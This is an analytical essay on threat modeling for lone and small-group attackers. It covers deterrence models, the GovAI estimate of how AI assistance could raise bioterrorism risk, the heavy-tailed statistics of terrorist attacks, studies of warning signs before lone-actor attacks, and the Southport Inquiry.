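# Threat modeling when misuse comes from many small, unpredictable actors

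## What do deterrence, attribution and intelligence work assume about attackers?

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would attack. Armies, police forces, banks and software companies all work from one, even if nobody has written it down. The model largely determines which defenses they choose, because a defense against one kind of attacker may not work against another. For example, a bank that expects armed robbers pays for guards and a time lock on the vault, while a bank that expects a dishonest clerk pays for audits and requires two people to sign for large transfers.

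For most of the twentieth century, national security planners pictured the attacker as another state, with good reason. According to *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, states dominated technological innovation in that period, and military or scientific elites limited who could get hold of the results. The picture has since widened to include some nonstate actors, but not the smallest ones. Austin Long's 2008 history of deterrence research at the think tank RAND sorts the opponents that the United States might want to deter into global rivals, regional powers and "significant" nonstate actors. Even the smallest of these is a group or a collection of groups. The list leaves out small actors, meaning individuals and groups of a few people without the backing of a state or a large organisation. Compared with the few strong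 opponents, these small actors form a long tail of a great many people who each do little or nothing.

### Deterrence as an inequality

To deter someone is to discourage an attack by changing what the attacker expects to get out of it. The idea is ancient. Long quotes a speech in Thucydides to the effect that fear stops nobody who expects to come out ahead, and his own definition, the manipulation of an adversary's estimate of costs and benefits, is a more careful version of the same thought. In its simplest form, a person attacks when

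*p × G > q × C*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is what success is worth to the attacker, *q* is the chance of punishment and *C* is what the punishment would cost. All four are the attacker's own estimates. An excellent lock that nobody knows about changes the true chance of success and deters no one. The same goes for threats: a potential aggressor has to know of the threat and understand its logic, as Mallory writes in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*.

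Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by raising the chance of punishment (*q*) or its severity (*C*). Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by lowering its chance of success (*p*). Suppose an attacker values success at 100 units and thinks he has a 50% chance of achieving it. He also thinks he has a 20% chance of receiving a punishment that he counts as a loss of 200. His expected gain is 50 and his expected loss is 40, so he attacks. If the police double the chance of catching him, his expected loss rises to 80 and he doesn't attack. If better locks instead cut his chance of success to 30%, his expected gain falls to 30 and he doesn't attack either.

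Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* illustrates deterrence by denial with a parked car. Cameras, an anti-theft device and leaving nothing on the seats make a thief more likely to try an easier target. This protects the owner but doesn't reduce theft on the street. The problem is known as displacement, in which offenders move to another tool, target or market when one is closed off.

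Denial can influence an opponent's calculation beforehand and also help stave off the attack itself, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) notes of the defences of states. A lock can stop a thief who never weighed the risks, but the threat of prison doesn't protect his victim if it fails to deter him. Mallory also prefers denial wherever it is feasible, but for a different reason. He argues that punishment requires continuous coercion, while denial gives the defender some control over events.

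The short inequality leaves something out, and the omission matters a good deal for small actors. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, has an aggressor hold back when

*p × G − K < S*

where *K* is the cost of fighting, which punishment raises, and *S* is the payoff from the status quo, or what the aggressor has if he does nothing. Now take a person who means to die in the attack and to whom no punishment matters. In the short inequality *C* is zero, so any chance of success above zero tips him into attacking, and denial could deter him only by making success impossible. With *S* in the picture, denial can work on him earlier, provided that he has something in his present life, or some other plan, that he would not trade for a probable failure. If *S* is close to nothing, or worse than nothing, he is hard to reach by either route. Long brings in prospect theory,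 a branch of behavioural economics, to make a related point: people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they face a loss, so most of them leave the status quo alone as long as it is not itself a path to loss.

In Nakao's model, the defender does not know *S*, only how likely each value is. The risk of war is the probability that *S* is lower than what the aggressor expects from fighting. Nakao models a single aggressor, but if a million people were in that position, the same distribution would give roughly the share of them who would attack. Deterrence can shrink that share but is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

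Nakao also considers how a defender should divide her resources between punishment and denial. A weak defender should spend everything on punishment, because a small force barely changes the odds of a battle, while punishment hurts in proportion to its size. A defender of middling strength should put everything into denial, and only a dominant one should invest in both. The model has no *q* because it assumes that punishment is certain to reach an aggressor who fights. That assumption suits states, but when nobody knows who the attacker is, *q* may be the whole difficulty.

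### Attribution and intelligence-led defence

Attribution is working out who carried out an attack. It is part of *q*, since nobody can punish an unknown person, and it depends on the attacker leaving something that points back to him, such as a launch site, a trail of money or an accomplice who talks. It is easier when the suspects are few enough to check one by one. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States show how slow attribution can be when neither condition holds. Investigators took seven years to name a culprit, and people still disputed the answer when Wittes (2010) wrote about the case in *Innovation's Darker Future*. Sometimes the authorities do not even know that an attack has happened. In 1984 followers of a religious sect in Oregon caused an outbreak of food poisoning, and investigators took a year to realise that it was deliberate. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed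 three people with bombs over seventeen years. He was identified because he wanted people to read his manifesto, and his brother recognised him after two newspapers printed it.

Intelligence-led defence means finding plots in advance through informants, intercepted messages and the tracing of networks. It depends on the attacker dealing with other people while he plans, for example by recruiting, asking for advice, taking orders or buying things from someone who remembers him. Every added member of a plot is one more person who might inform on it. After informants got into American white supremacist organisations in the 1980s, the activist Louis Beam promoted "leaderless resistance", in which small cells act without a command above them. In the 1990s another activist, Alex Curtis, went further and urged followers to act alone, with no membership and no meetings. He ran a magazine to spread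 this advice, which led the FBI to investigate him for two years. The number of possible attackers is a further difficulty. Wittes argues that surveillance, deterrence and controls on the spread of weapons become less and less suited to the task once every student in a biological laboratory and everyone with a home computer is a possible threat.

### Six assumptions and three attackers

These methods rest on assumptions that planners seldom spell out, because a hostile state satisfies nearly all of them.

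- Attackers are few. RAND's Andrew Marshall argued in 1966 that an analyst can estimate a country's military power only relative to some other country or alliance. An analyst can make such a comparison for four or five opponents, but not for a million.
- The defender can identify them, before the attack or at least soon after it.
- They value something that the defender can threaten and can also spare. Long takes the second half of this from the economist Thomas Schelling: a threat gives no reason to hold back unless the target believes that holding back will keep him safe.
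- They weigh costs. Deterrence presumes "a high order of rationality and calculability", in the words of Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*. Mallory reports that later theorists settled for limited rationality, but he still puts an opponent who is totally insensitive to risk beyond the reach of deterrence.
- They communicate while planning.
- They expect to act again. A defender's reputation for carrying out threats matters to an opponent who has watched earlier rounds and will be there for the next one. Punishing him for one attack can also discourage his second.

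Three simplified attackers are useful for testing the list: a state with missiles, a ransomware affiliate, and a lone attacker who expects to die. A ransomware affiliate is a criminal who rents ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) from its operators and shares the ransom with them.

| Assumption | State with missiles | Ransomware affiliate | Solitary attacker who expects to die |
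|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers are few | Yes | No, and others can take his place | No, the candidates are a whole population |
| The defender can identify them | Yes, a missile has a launch site | In part: a false name online, a real person behind it | Often only after the attack |
| They value something the defender can threaten | Yes: territory, forces, the rulers' hold on power | Yes: money and liberty | Perhaps the success of the attack itself, and little else |
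| They weigh costs | Mostly | Yes, it is a business | Sometimes, but not the cost of punishment |
| They communicate while planning | Yes, through a chain of command | Yes, with the operators at least | Not necessarily |
| They expect to act again | Yes | Yes | No |

The affiliate differs from the state mainly in the top two rows. He wants to spend his money and carry out another attack next month, and he cannot work without the people who rent him the software. If police can find him, ordinary deterrent threats ought to have some effect on him.

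Solitary attackers are harder to deter, though they may be quite rational. *Deterring Terrorism*, by Trager and Zagorcheva, disputes the case that terrorists cannot be deterred, which rests partly on two separate claims: that they are irrational, and that they are so motivated that they are willing to die. A person may choose his target, day and method with great care and still give no weight to *C*, so he can be rational and indifferent to prison. The debate about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 was also mostly about organisations. The American national security strategy played down deterrence in 2002 and brought it back in 2006. An organisation that sends out suicide bombers still has leaders who would rather live and money it would rather keep, whereas a solitary attacker has no separate leader to deter.

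Libicki's account of punishment also applies differently to individuals than to states. He argues that a threatened reprisal must be believable and painful enough to outweigh the gain, and that between states these requirements conflict because a very harsh reprisal invites retaliation and so sounds like a bluff. An individual cannot retaliate against a government in that way. Hardly anyone doubts that a state is willing to imprison a murderer, but people may doubt that it will find him or that he cares about being punished.

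### The worry that technology arms individuals

Writers worried that technology would put the destructive power of states into private hands long before AI systems could help anyone do anything dangerous. The best-known early statement is Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* essay by a computer engineer who was then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that building nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to require large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge would be enough to use them, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of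 Joy's, and Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Joy rejected defensive shields as either unachievable in time or dangerous in themselves. He proposed relinquishment, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons, which was based on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to create the first time but easy to copy afterwards. He conceded that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, because the new technologies were mostly commercial. Relinquishment is attractive because it needs none of the six assumptions, since attackers' motives don't matter if nobody has the ability to attack. But it has to happen before the knowledge spreads, and Joy's sense of timing was uneven. He thought a breakthrough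 to self-replicating nanomachines was quite likely within twenty years, and it has not happened.

Wittes, a legal scholar at the Brookings Institution, thought the moment had already passed for biology. His 2010 paper opens with a graduate student who secretly makes and spreads a contagious disease and dies before anyone suspects him. Dozens of groups claim the attack, and the authorities cannot tell whether a state, a terrorist group or a lone individual is responsible. Wittes then looks at how the United States has treated earlier dangerous technologies, making gun ownership a constitutional right and keeping nuclear weapons a total state monopoly. He thought neither approach suits biotechnology, because it developed in the open, its materials are neither scarce nor expensive, and research that cures disease is hard to separate from research that causes it. He expected security to become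 partly the business of thousands of companies and universities, because they, not the government, hold the technology.

In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) ask how to govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". They describe it as a world of many-to-many threats and defences, and their main examples are networked computers, biotechnology and robotics. Beyond casualties, they worry that a state that can no longer protect its citizens may lose its claim on them. In the Enlightenment tradition of political thought, citizens give up part of their liberty in return for that protection.

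All of this concerns what people could do. Wittes acknowledged in 2010 that the more one reads about biological threats, the more puzzling it becomes that no catastrophic attack has happened. He set his imagined epidemic in 2025, and that year passed without one. Perhaps very few of the people who could carry out such an attack want to, or perhaps it is much harder than the published science suggests. The two explanations lead to quite different forecasts as abilities spread.

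## How does the danger grow as more people become capable?

The two explanations correspond to two factors in a short formula. Take a group of *N* people. A share *a* of them are able to carry out some kind of attack, and a share *r* of the able ones try in a given year. On average the group then produces *N × a × r* attempts a year. Groups differ a good deal in skill and temper, so it is best to multiply within each group and then add up:

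*expected attacks = (N₁ × a₁ × r₁) + (N₂ × a₂ × r₂) + …*

The chance of at least one attack takes another step. If one person's decision has no bearing on another's, the chance that nobody attacks is everyone's chance of not attacking, all multiplied together. When there are many people and each is very unlikely to attack, that product comes very close to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the expected number. So

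*chance of at least one attack = 1 − e^(−expected attacks)*

When the expected number of attacks a year is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one attack, so 0.02 expected attacks means a chance of about 2%. As the expected number rises, the chance levels off, reaching 86% at two expected attacks a year and 98% at four. At that level the expected number is the more useful figure.

A hundred million people who each have a one-in-a-billion chance of attacking add as much to the expected number of attacks as a hundred people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, so a threat model that covers only the smaller group leaves out half of their combined danger.

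### A worked case: one person and an epidemic

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, puts numbers into a formula of this kind. He considers a narrow danger, in which an individual or a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He sorts the possible attackers by education and counts only those who could afford the equipment.

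He then compares a baseline with a future in which AI systems have passed two tests. In the first test, a controlled trial finds that AI enables another 10% of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to make such a virus in a laboratory. In the second, a panel of security specialists rates attack plans that graduates wrote with AI help as satisfactory. The comparison leaves out any safeguards that AI companies might add. The numbers of attempts in the table come from multiplying his point estimates.

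| Group | Number | Able, baseline | Trying per million a year, baseline | Attempts a year, baseline | Able, with AI | Trying per million a year, with AI | Attempts a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.009 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 0.03 | 0.006 | 11% | 0.06 | 0.132 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.040 |
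| Total | | | | 0.017 | | | 0.190 |

With AI, the expected number of attempts by people who could make the virus rises about elevenfold, from one in roughly sixty years to one in a little over five. The chance of at least one attempt in a given year rises from 1.7% to 17%. The PhDs become twice as dangerous, but their share of the total danger falls from about half to a tenth. In the baseline, a security service that watched a few tens of thousands of skilled biologists would cover about half of the danger. With AI, nine tenths of the danger comes from more than four million newly or barely capable people whom no one has a reason to watch.

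Most of these attempts would not cause an epidemic. Some people who could make a virus in a good laboratory would fail outside one, because they could not get the materials or because the police found them. The body of the report estimates that about 65% of capable PhDs and 26% of other capable people would get through, and Righetti explains that experts have more plausible cover for what they are doing. The report's summary table labels this row the wrong way round, giving 67% for PhDs and 33% for everybody else as the shares who "would still be caught or stopped". If that label were right, well over 250,000 people would be able to carry out the whole plan, but the published figure is 89,000.

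Righetti also puts the chance that a released virus takes off at about 20%. Multiplying the point estimates gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% in the baseline and 1.1% with AI. His published results are 0.15% (with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The close match is partly luck, because the published figures are medians from 100,000 simulated runs that draw every input at random from its range, and the medians of skewed quantities do not add up to the median of their total. For attempts that get past the practical obstacles, the baseline medians of the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% a year, which sum to 0.5%, while the median for all three together is 1%. This is because in many runs at least one of the groups draws a high value, which raises the total.

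Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. The group's median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and the six experts' from 0.2% to 0.6%. The experts expected AI to increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a smaller rise than Righetti's, from 89,000 to 981,000. The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had read his reasoning and figures before giving their own. Some individual ranges did not overlap.

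### How much depends on the wish to try

Righetti assumes that AI would make people more willing to try as well as more able. If people learn that a method has become much easier, more of them may consider it, so he doubles the rate of trying among everyone except the PhDs. The doubling accounts for half of the increase in expected attempts. Without it, they would rise to 0.10 a year instead of 0.19.

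Hardly anyone knows what these rates are. Righetti compared starting an epidemic with acts such as mass shootings and murder-suicides by airline pilots, and he thinks it would be at least ten times rarer than either. He also surveyed experts and forecasters, and a few gave answers so high that he suspected they had misread the question.

One of his comparisons overstates the rate of plots to kill American presidents by a factor of about thirty. The body of the report gives about 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million people a year. An appendix uses the same 32 plots since the Second World War and correctly gets one per 400 million person-years, because 175 million adults over almost eighty years make about 14 billion person-years. The appendix then averages the results of its methods and gets about one in a billion a year for an ordinary person, well below every rate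 in the table above.

Suppose the true rate is one in a billion for everybody. Expected attempts are then 0.0004 a year in the baseline and 0.004 with AI, forty times lower than in the table, but the increase is still tenfold. The increase comes from the number of capable people, while the level depends on how willing they are. A person can therefore accept Righetti's account of how AI changes the risk and still think the risk is tiny.

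The historical record does little to narrow down the level of danger. At the baseline rates, the chance of seeing no attempt by a capable person in twenty years is about 71%. At rates ten times lower it is 97%, so twenty years without an attempt is consistent with either. It is evidence against rates ten times higher, at which the chance would be only 3%.

### Do ability and motive ever meet in one person?

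The formula multiplies ability by willingness within each group as if the two were independent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that they "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. In Nakao's model, the status quo is worth too much to such a person. People who want to kill strangers tend to lack the skill or discipline to release a plague, so they are more likely to use guns.

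Amodei acknowledges exceptions, including Kaczynski; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001; and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Such people are rare, and even they did not use a contagious agent. He worries that AI would give disturbed loners the abilities of a virologist, ending the separation that has protected everyone.

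Mathematically, he is right up to a point. However strong the negative correlation between ability and motive, it stops mattering once everyone is able, because ability no longer varies. Only the number of people who would try, *N × r*, then matters. At Righetti's baseline rates, applied to the whole of each group, that is about 2.6 people a year.

This ceiling also offers a check on the rates. If 2.6 people a year are already willing to put a month or more into such a project, most of them should be failing now, and some of those failures should be discovered. A database of terrorist interest in unconventional weapons lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, which is fewer than one every two years. Either the rates are too high or the records miss most attempts. Righetti leans towards the second explanation. Public sources show about eight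 American incidents with the poison ricin this century, while some specialists he spoke to believed that more than ten people a year had the intention.

Righetti and Amodei disagree about whether educated people are more or less likely to attempt an attack, though neither mentions the disagreement. Righetti treats PhDs as thirty times more likely to try than people without a STEM degree, because a biologist is more aware that the option exists and someone who expects to succeed has more reason to start. Righetti and Amodei may be describing different things. Biologists could well be less likely to want to kill at random, but those who do are surely more likely to want to use a virus. Amodei also concedes some evidence against his picture of the killer as a man without education. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated.

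The forecast depends on why experts are more willing to try. If it is mainly because they know they could do it, giving millions of others the same ability should raise their willingness too, perhaps by far more than Righetti's factor of two. If every capable person tried at the PhDs' rate, expected attempts with AI would be 1.3 a year, nearly seven times the figure in the table. If the gap in willingness instead reflects the kind of person who gets a biology doctorate, or grudges that develop from working in a laboratory, AI would leave the gap about the same.

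### Is knowledge what attackers lack?

AI systems mainly supply knowledge and advice, and some specialists doubt that these are scarce. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a 2026 survey of expert opinion by the AI news site Transformer, points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, and the deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that having the skill does not mean wanting to use it. But she cautions that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen such attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else held people back.

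The other scarce thing may be hands-on skill. A textbook does not teach anyone to handle tiny volumes of liquid without contaminating them, and experts told Righetti that new students need months to get through a protocol even under supervision. Others told him that much of this argument rests on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, that the techniques have become simpler since, and that a few beginners learn very fast. Some thought that a trained biologist would struggle outside his own specialty, while others thought that most novices could manage with online courses. A trial with 153 novices in early 2026 found no significant help from the AI models of mid-2025, but models have improved a great deal since.

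Persistence matters as much as dexterity in Righetti's account. He estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time required. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The median estimate in his survey was that a STEM graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months' work and a 7% chance after a year, so nearly all of the present danger from this group comes from the few who keep going. An AI system that helped only those few would add little. To multiply the number of capable people, it would have to make success possible for those who give up after a few months.

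Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that disturbed people may lack the patience for a project of several months. They may also be put off by a biological weapon because it could infect them, is hard to aim, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection", because motives can change for no reason and ideological terrorists have often been patient. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes easy, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

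This argument uses the same formula, and it is valid, but the total over millions of people is large only if each person's chance, *r*, is not too small. "It only has to happen once" holds for any *r* above zero, and the sceptics' case is about how large *r* is. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were still more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Sophisticated attackers account for about half of the danger in the table's baseline column, but only a tenth in its AI column.

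### When attackers copy one another

The exponential formula assumes that people decide independently, but they do not. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. Imitation can make the risk either higher or lower than the formula gives.

Suppose that expected attempts average 0.19 a year, as in the table, but imitation makes them cluster. In nine years out of ten the expected number is 0.05, and in the tenth, after some widely reported event, it is 1.45. Averaged over the ten years, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 12%, down from 17% if attempts were independent. The chance of two or more rises from 1.6% to 4.4%, and in the tenth year it is above 40%.

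If attacks come in waves, a run of quiet years is less reassuring than it would be if attackers acted independently, because the wave may not have come yet. A defence sized for the average year would also fail during a wave, when police, laboratories and hospitals might face several attacks at once. It is unclear how likely epidemic terrorism is to come in waves. Righetti notes that COVID-19, which showed the world what a virus can do, does not seem to have raised the interest of Islamic State or al-Qaeda in biological weapons, though he adds that lone actors may behave differently.

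### A few attacks cause most of the deaths

So far every attack has counted as one. The deaths are distributed very unevenly, and the pattern is one of the better-established facts about terrorism. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 that killed anyone killed 4.35 people on average, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, which is about 7% of all the deaths in the set. They found that above a dozen or so deaths the sizes follow a power law, meaning that the frequency of attacks of size *x* is proportional to

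*x^(−α)*

with *α* close to 2.4. An attack twice as deadly as another is then about five times rarer, and this holds whether the smaller one killed 20 people or 200. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. (The term describes the sizes of attacks, whereas the long tail of small actors describes people.) The familiar bell curve behaves quite differently. Clauset and colleagues illustrate the difference by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the real average, in which case one of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

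We can calculate from the exponent how much of the harm the deadliest attacks cause. Among attacks in the power-law range, the deadliest 10% account for about half of the deaths and the deadliest 1% for about a quarter. Police who prevented the smallest 90% of these attacks would therefore save fewer than half of the lives.

The same exponent implies that the death toll of the worst attack grows roughly as the number of attacks raised to the power 1/(*α* − 1), which is about 0.7. If more people carry out attacks drawn from the same distribution, and the number of attacks rises tenfold, the worst will typically be about five times as deadly, even if no attacker has become any better at killing.

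Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the attacks of 11 September were an outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed 11 September, and fitted curves to the largest of the remaining attacks. They repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data, each time calculating the chance that a record of this length would include an event at least as large as 11 September. The estimated chance was 11% to 35%, so the other attacks gave no grounds for ruling out one of that size.

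The exact shape of the tail is less certain than the general pattern. The 2007 paper rejected the log-normal as an alternative to the power law, but Clauset and Woodard could not distinguish between the power law, the log-normal and a third curve using their data. Both papers also treat attacks as independent, an acknowledged idealisation. The record consists mostly of attacks with bombs and guns. Biological attacks killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, so the history of terrorism provides almost no evidence about how bad an engineered epidemic could be.

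To estimate the deaths from an epidemic, Righetti uses natural pandemics, which are also heavy-tailed. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths for each epidemic that takes off. Most of the estimates he reviewed fall between 1 million and 4.5 million, but the range drops to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. More than half of the expected harm therefore comes from these rare epidemics, which nobody has enough data to estimate.

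A similar problem affects his headline figures of 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline and 14,000 with AI. Both are medians of very lopsided ranges, and the average is a better guide for decisions about money or lives. If the baseline range follows a log-normal curve, as he assumes for many of his inputs, its average is about 9,000 deaths a year, more than four times the median.

Severity can also change while the number of people involved stays the same. Righetti's second scenario adds an AI system or other tool that helps find more dangerous viruses. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

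## Who attacks alone, and do they give warning?

A forecast of this kind needs estimates of how many people would try an attack and how many of them would be stopped in time. The only direct evidence on either comes from people who have already tried. Researchers have compiled several collections of cases involving lone actors, meaning people who plan and carry out an attack without direction from a group. These collections can help test an assumption behind intelligence-led defence, that attackers communicate while they plan. They cannot supply the rate at which people try, because they leave out those who considered an attack but went no further.

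The best-known academic collection of cases is by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, who in 2014 studied 119 people who had committed or planned lone-actor terrorism and found no common profile. The main official collection is the Department of Justice's *Lone Offender* (2019), for which FBI analysts examined 52 attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. The FBI included only cases in which the attacker was both the main planner and the main actor and had a social, political or ideological goal. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the attackers killed 258 people and injured 982.

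All 52 were men, aged from 15 to 88, but they otherwise had little in common. Three quarters had at least some college education, which supports Amodei's concession about educated terrorists. Just over half were neither working nor studying when they attacked, and 40% had been suicidal at some point. John Wyman, who led the FBI unit responsible, told UPI (2019) that there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for telling whether a person is a threat.

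A consortium led by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, compiled the largest European collection of cases, covering 120 lone actors. The consortium classed 38% of the cases as religiously inspired and 33% as right-wing. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) reports the collection's data on warnings.

### What other people knew

Leakage is when an attacker tells or hints to others beforehand what they plan to do. Some studies also count expressing extreme views, which is one reason researchers' figures differ so much. The results of Gill, Horgan and Deckert in this table come from Rose and Morrison (2021), *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*.

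| Study | Cases | Others knew of the views | Others knew of the intention | Others knew of the preparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119, including people who only planned an attack | 79% | 64% (family and friends) | 58% |
| FBI | 52 attacks | Concern about behaviour in every case | No figure | 25% |
| Ellis and Pantucci | 120, including plots | 46% for views and intention together | (see left) | No figure |

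*FBI Study on 'Lone Offender Terrorism' Reveals Common Traits Among Attackers* (Neavling) reports that people around the attacker had expressed concern about his behaviour in all 52 cases the FBI studied. In 83% of cases he had been hostile or aggressive before. But someone else knew about his research, planning or preparation in only a quarter of cases. Relatives and acquaintances typically knew that he was angry, and often why, without knowing that he had picked a place and a date. In 96% of cases the attacker also produced writings or videos for other people to see, but that figure counts even a manifesto posted on the morning of the attack, which gives almost no warning.

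The gap between 58% and 25% is harder to explain. Part of it probably comes from the choice of cases. The FBI counted attacks, while Gill and his co-authors also counted people who had only planned one, so we should expect the FBI's figure to be lower. Suppose that 100 people plan attacks. Fifty of them tell somebody, and as a result the police stop half of those. The other fifty tell nobody, and the police stop none of them. Leakage is then 50% among all the planners but 33% among the 75 who go on to attack. The FBI's figure may also understate leakage among attackers, because a brother or friend who knew about the plan has good reason to deny it afterwards.

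Who hears the warning depends on the attacker's ideology. In the European collection, 45% of the leakage by religiously inspired attackers was to friends or family, compared with 18% for right-wing attackers, who were more likely to post online. Rose and Morrison used court records from 2014 to 2019 to study 31 Americans whom Islamic State had inspired but not directed. The 31 tended to express general support for the group in public writing online, but usually disclosed an intention to attack, or details of an attack, by word of mouth to people they believed were fellow sympathisers. Monitoring public posts would therefore pick up a lot of general support but miss most of the plans to attack.

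Some of these disclosures were prompted. Rose and Morrison found that leakage was associated with conversations with undercover FBI agents, and they excluded three other cases because agents had convinced the men that they were dealing with Islamic State officials. Court records probably overstate how much lone actors disclose without prompting.

Intelligence services are good at detecting attackers who move in circles they already watch. Ellis and Pantucci excluded attackers whom the police identified during or straight after an attack. Among the remaining religiously inspired cases, 88% of interventions were intelligence-led. Among the remaining right-wing cases, 40% came to light partly by chance, such as when the police were investigating another offence or the plotter accidentally set off his own device. Islamic State's magazine had advised its readers to keep numbers small, discuss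 little beforehand and avoid complicated purchases, which would help them avoid the kind of surveillance that caught its other followers.

### Southport

Relatives may know a good deal and still not report it. The best-documented recent example is the attack in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024, when a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class and wounded eight other children and two adults. In the Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), Sir Adrian Fulford reconstructs nearly five years of warnings.

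In October 2019, aged 13, the boy repeatedly carried a knife to school, intending to use it. That December he went back to the school with weapons to kill a particular pupil, could not reach him, and assaulted another at random. Between 2019 and 2021 his next school referred him three times to Prevent, a government programme meant to stop people becoming terrorists, after he had searched for material on school shootings and terrorist attacks. Counter-terrorism police closed the case each time. In March 2022 officers found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and had earlier thought about using poison, but they did not arrest him. In the week before the attack, his parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone. They told no one, because they feared the authorities would take him into care or custody.

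This boy gave ample warning, and it reached professionals as well as relatives. The Inquiry's "single most important conclusion" is that no organisation took responsibility for the danger he posed to others. Each agency assessed him, referred him elsewhere and closed its file. Information also got lost between agencies. When he changed schools in 2022, the old school sent his records, but the new one did not open them until after the murders.

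His lack of a cause also made an effective response less likely. In *The Southport Inquiry*, her April 2026 statement to Parliament as Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood said that he did not reach Channel, the part of Prevent that offers individual mentoring, because he had no fixed ideology, although the guidance at the time did not require one. She also acknowledged a gap in the criminal law, which punished preparation for a terrorist attack but had no equivalent offence for planning a massacre without an ideology.

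The government has since promised to close that gap. In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), ministers agreed with all 67 recommendations and announced a taskforce on extreme violence without ideology. The Inquiry's second phase, which concerns people fixated on violence, began on 8 July 2026, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026). Its report is due in spring 2027.

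The Inquiry thinks it highly likely that proper arrangements would have prevented the attack. That may be right about this boy, whose record was extreme. It is less clear what would happen if agencies treated everyone who shares some of his characteristics the same way. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review by the programme's interim commissioner, reports that police judged 87% of the people referred in 2023–24 unsuitable for Channel. Anderson argued that Prevent should keep taking people who are fascinated by violence but have no ideology. He also found that referrals had risen sharply since Southport and that the panels deciding individual cases were struggling. Panels are supposed to spend thirty minutes on each case, but some had cut this to twenty, and one he attended was down to ten.

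### Attackers without a clear cause

European governments see Southport as part of a trend. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), its agenda against terrorism, describes "less ideologically driven actors" and says that a fascination with violence was a primary motive in many lone-actor attacks. Almost a third of terrorist suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20, it reports, and the youngest was 12. The Commission lists nihilism among the newer motives in a footnote, and also points to the online networks "764" and "Com", whose members share violent material and coerce vulnerable children into harming themselves or others. In the United States, the FBI adopted the category "nihilistic violent extremism" in 2025 for crimes that stem mainly from hatred of society and a wish to see it collapse.

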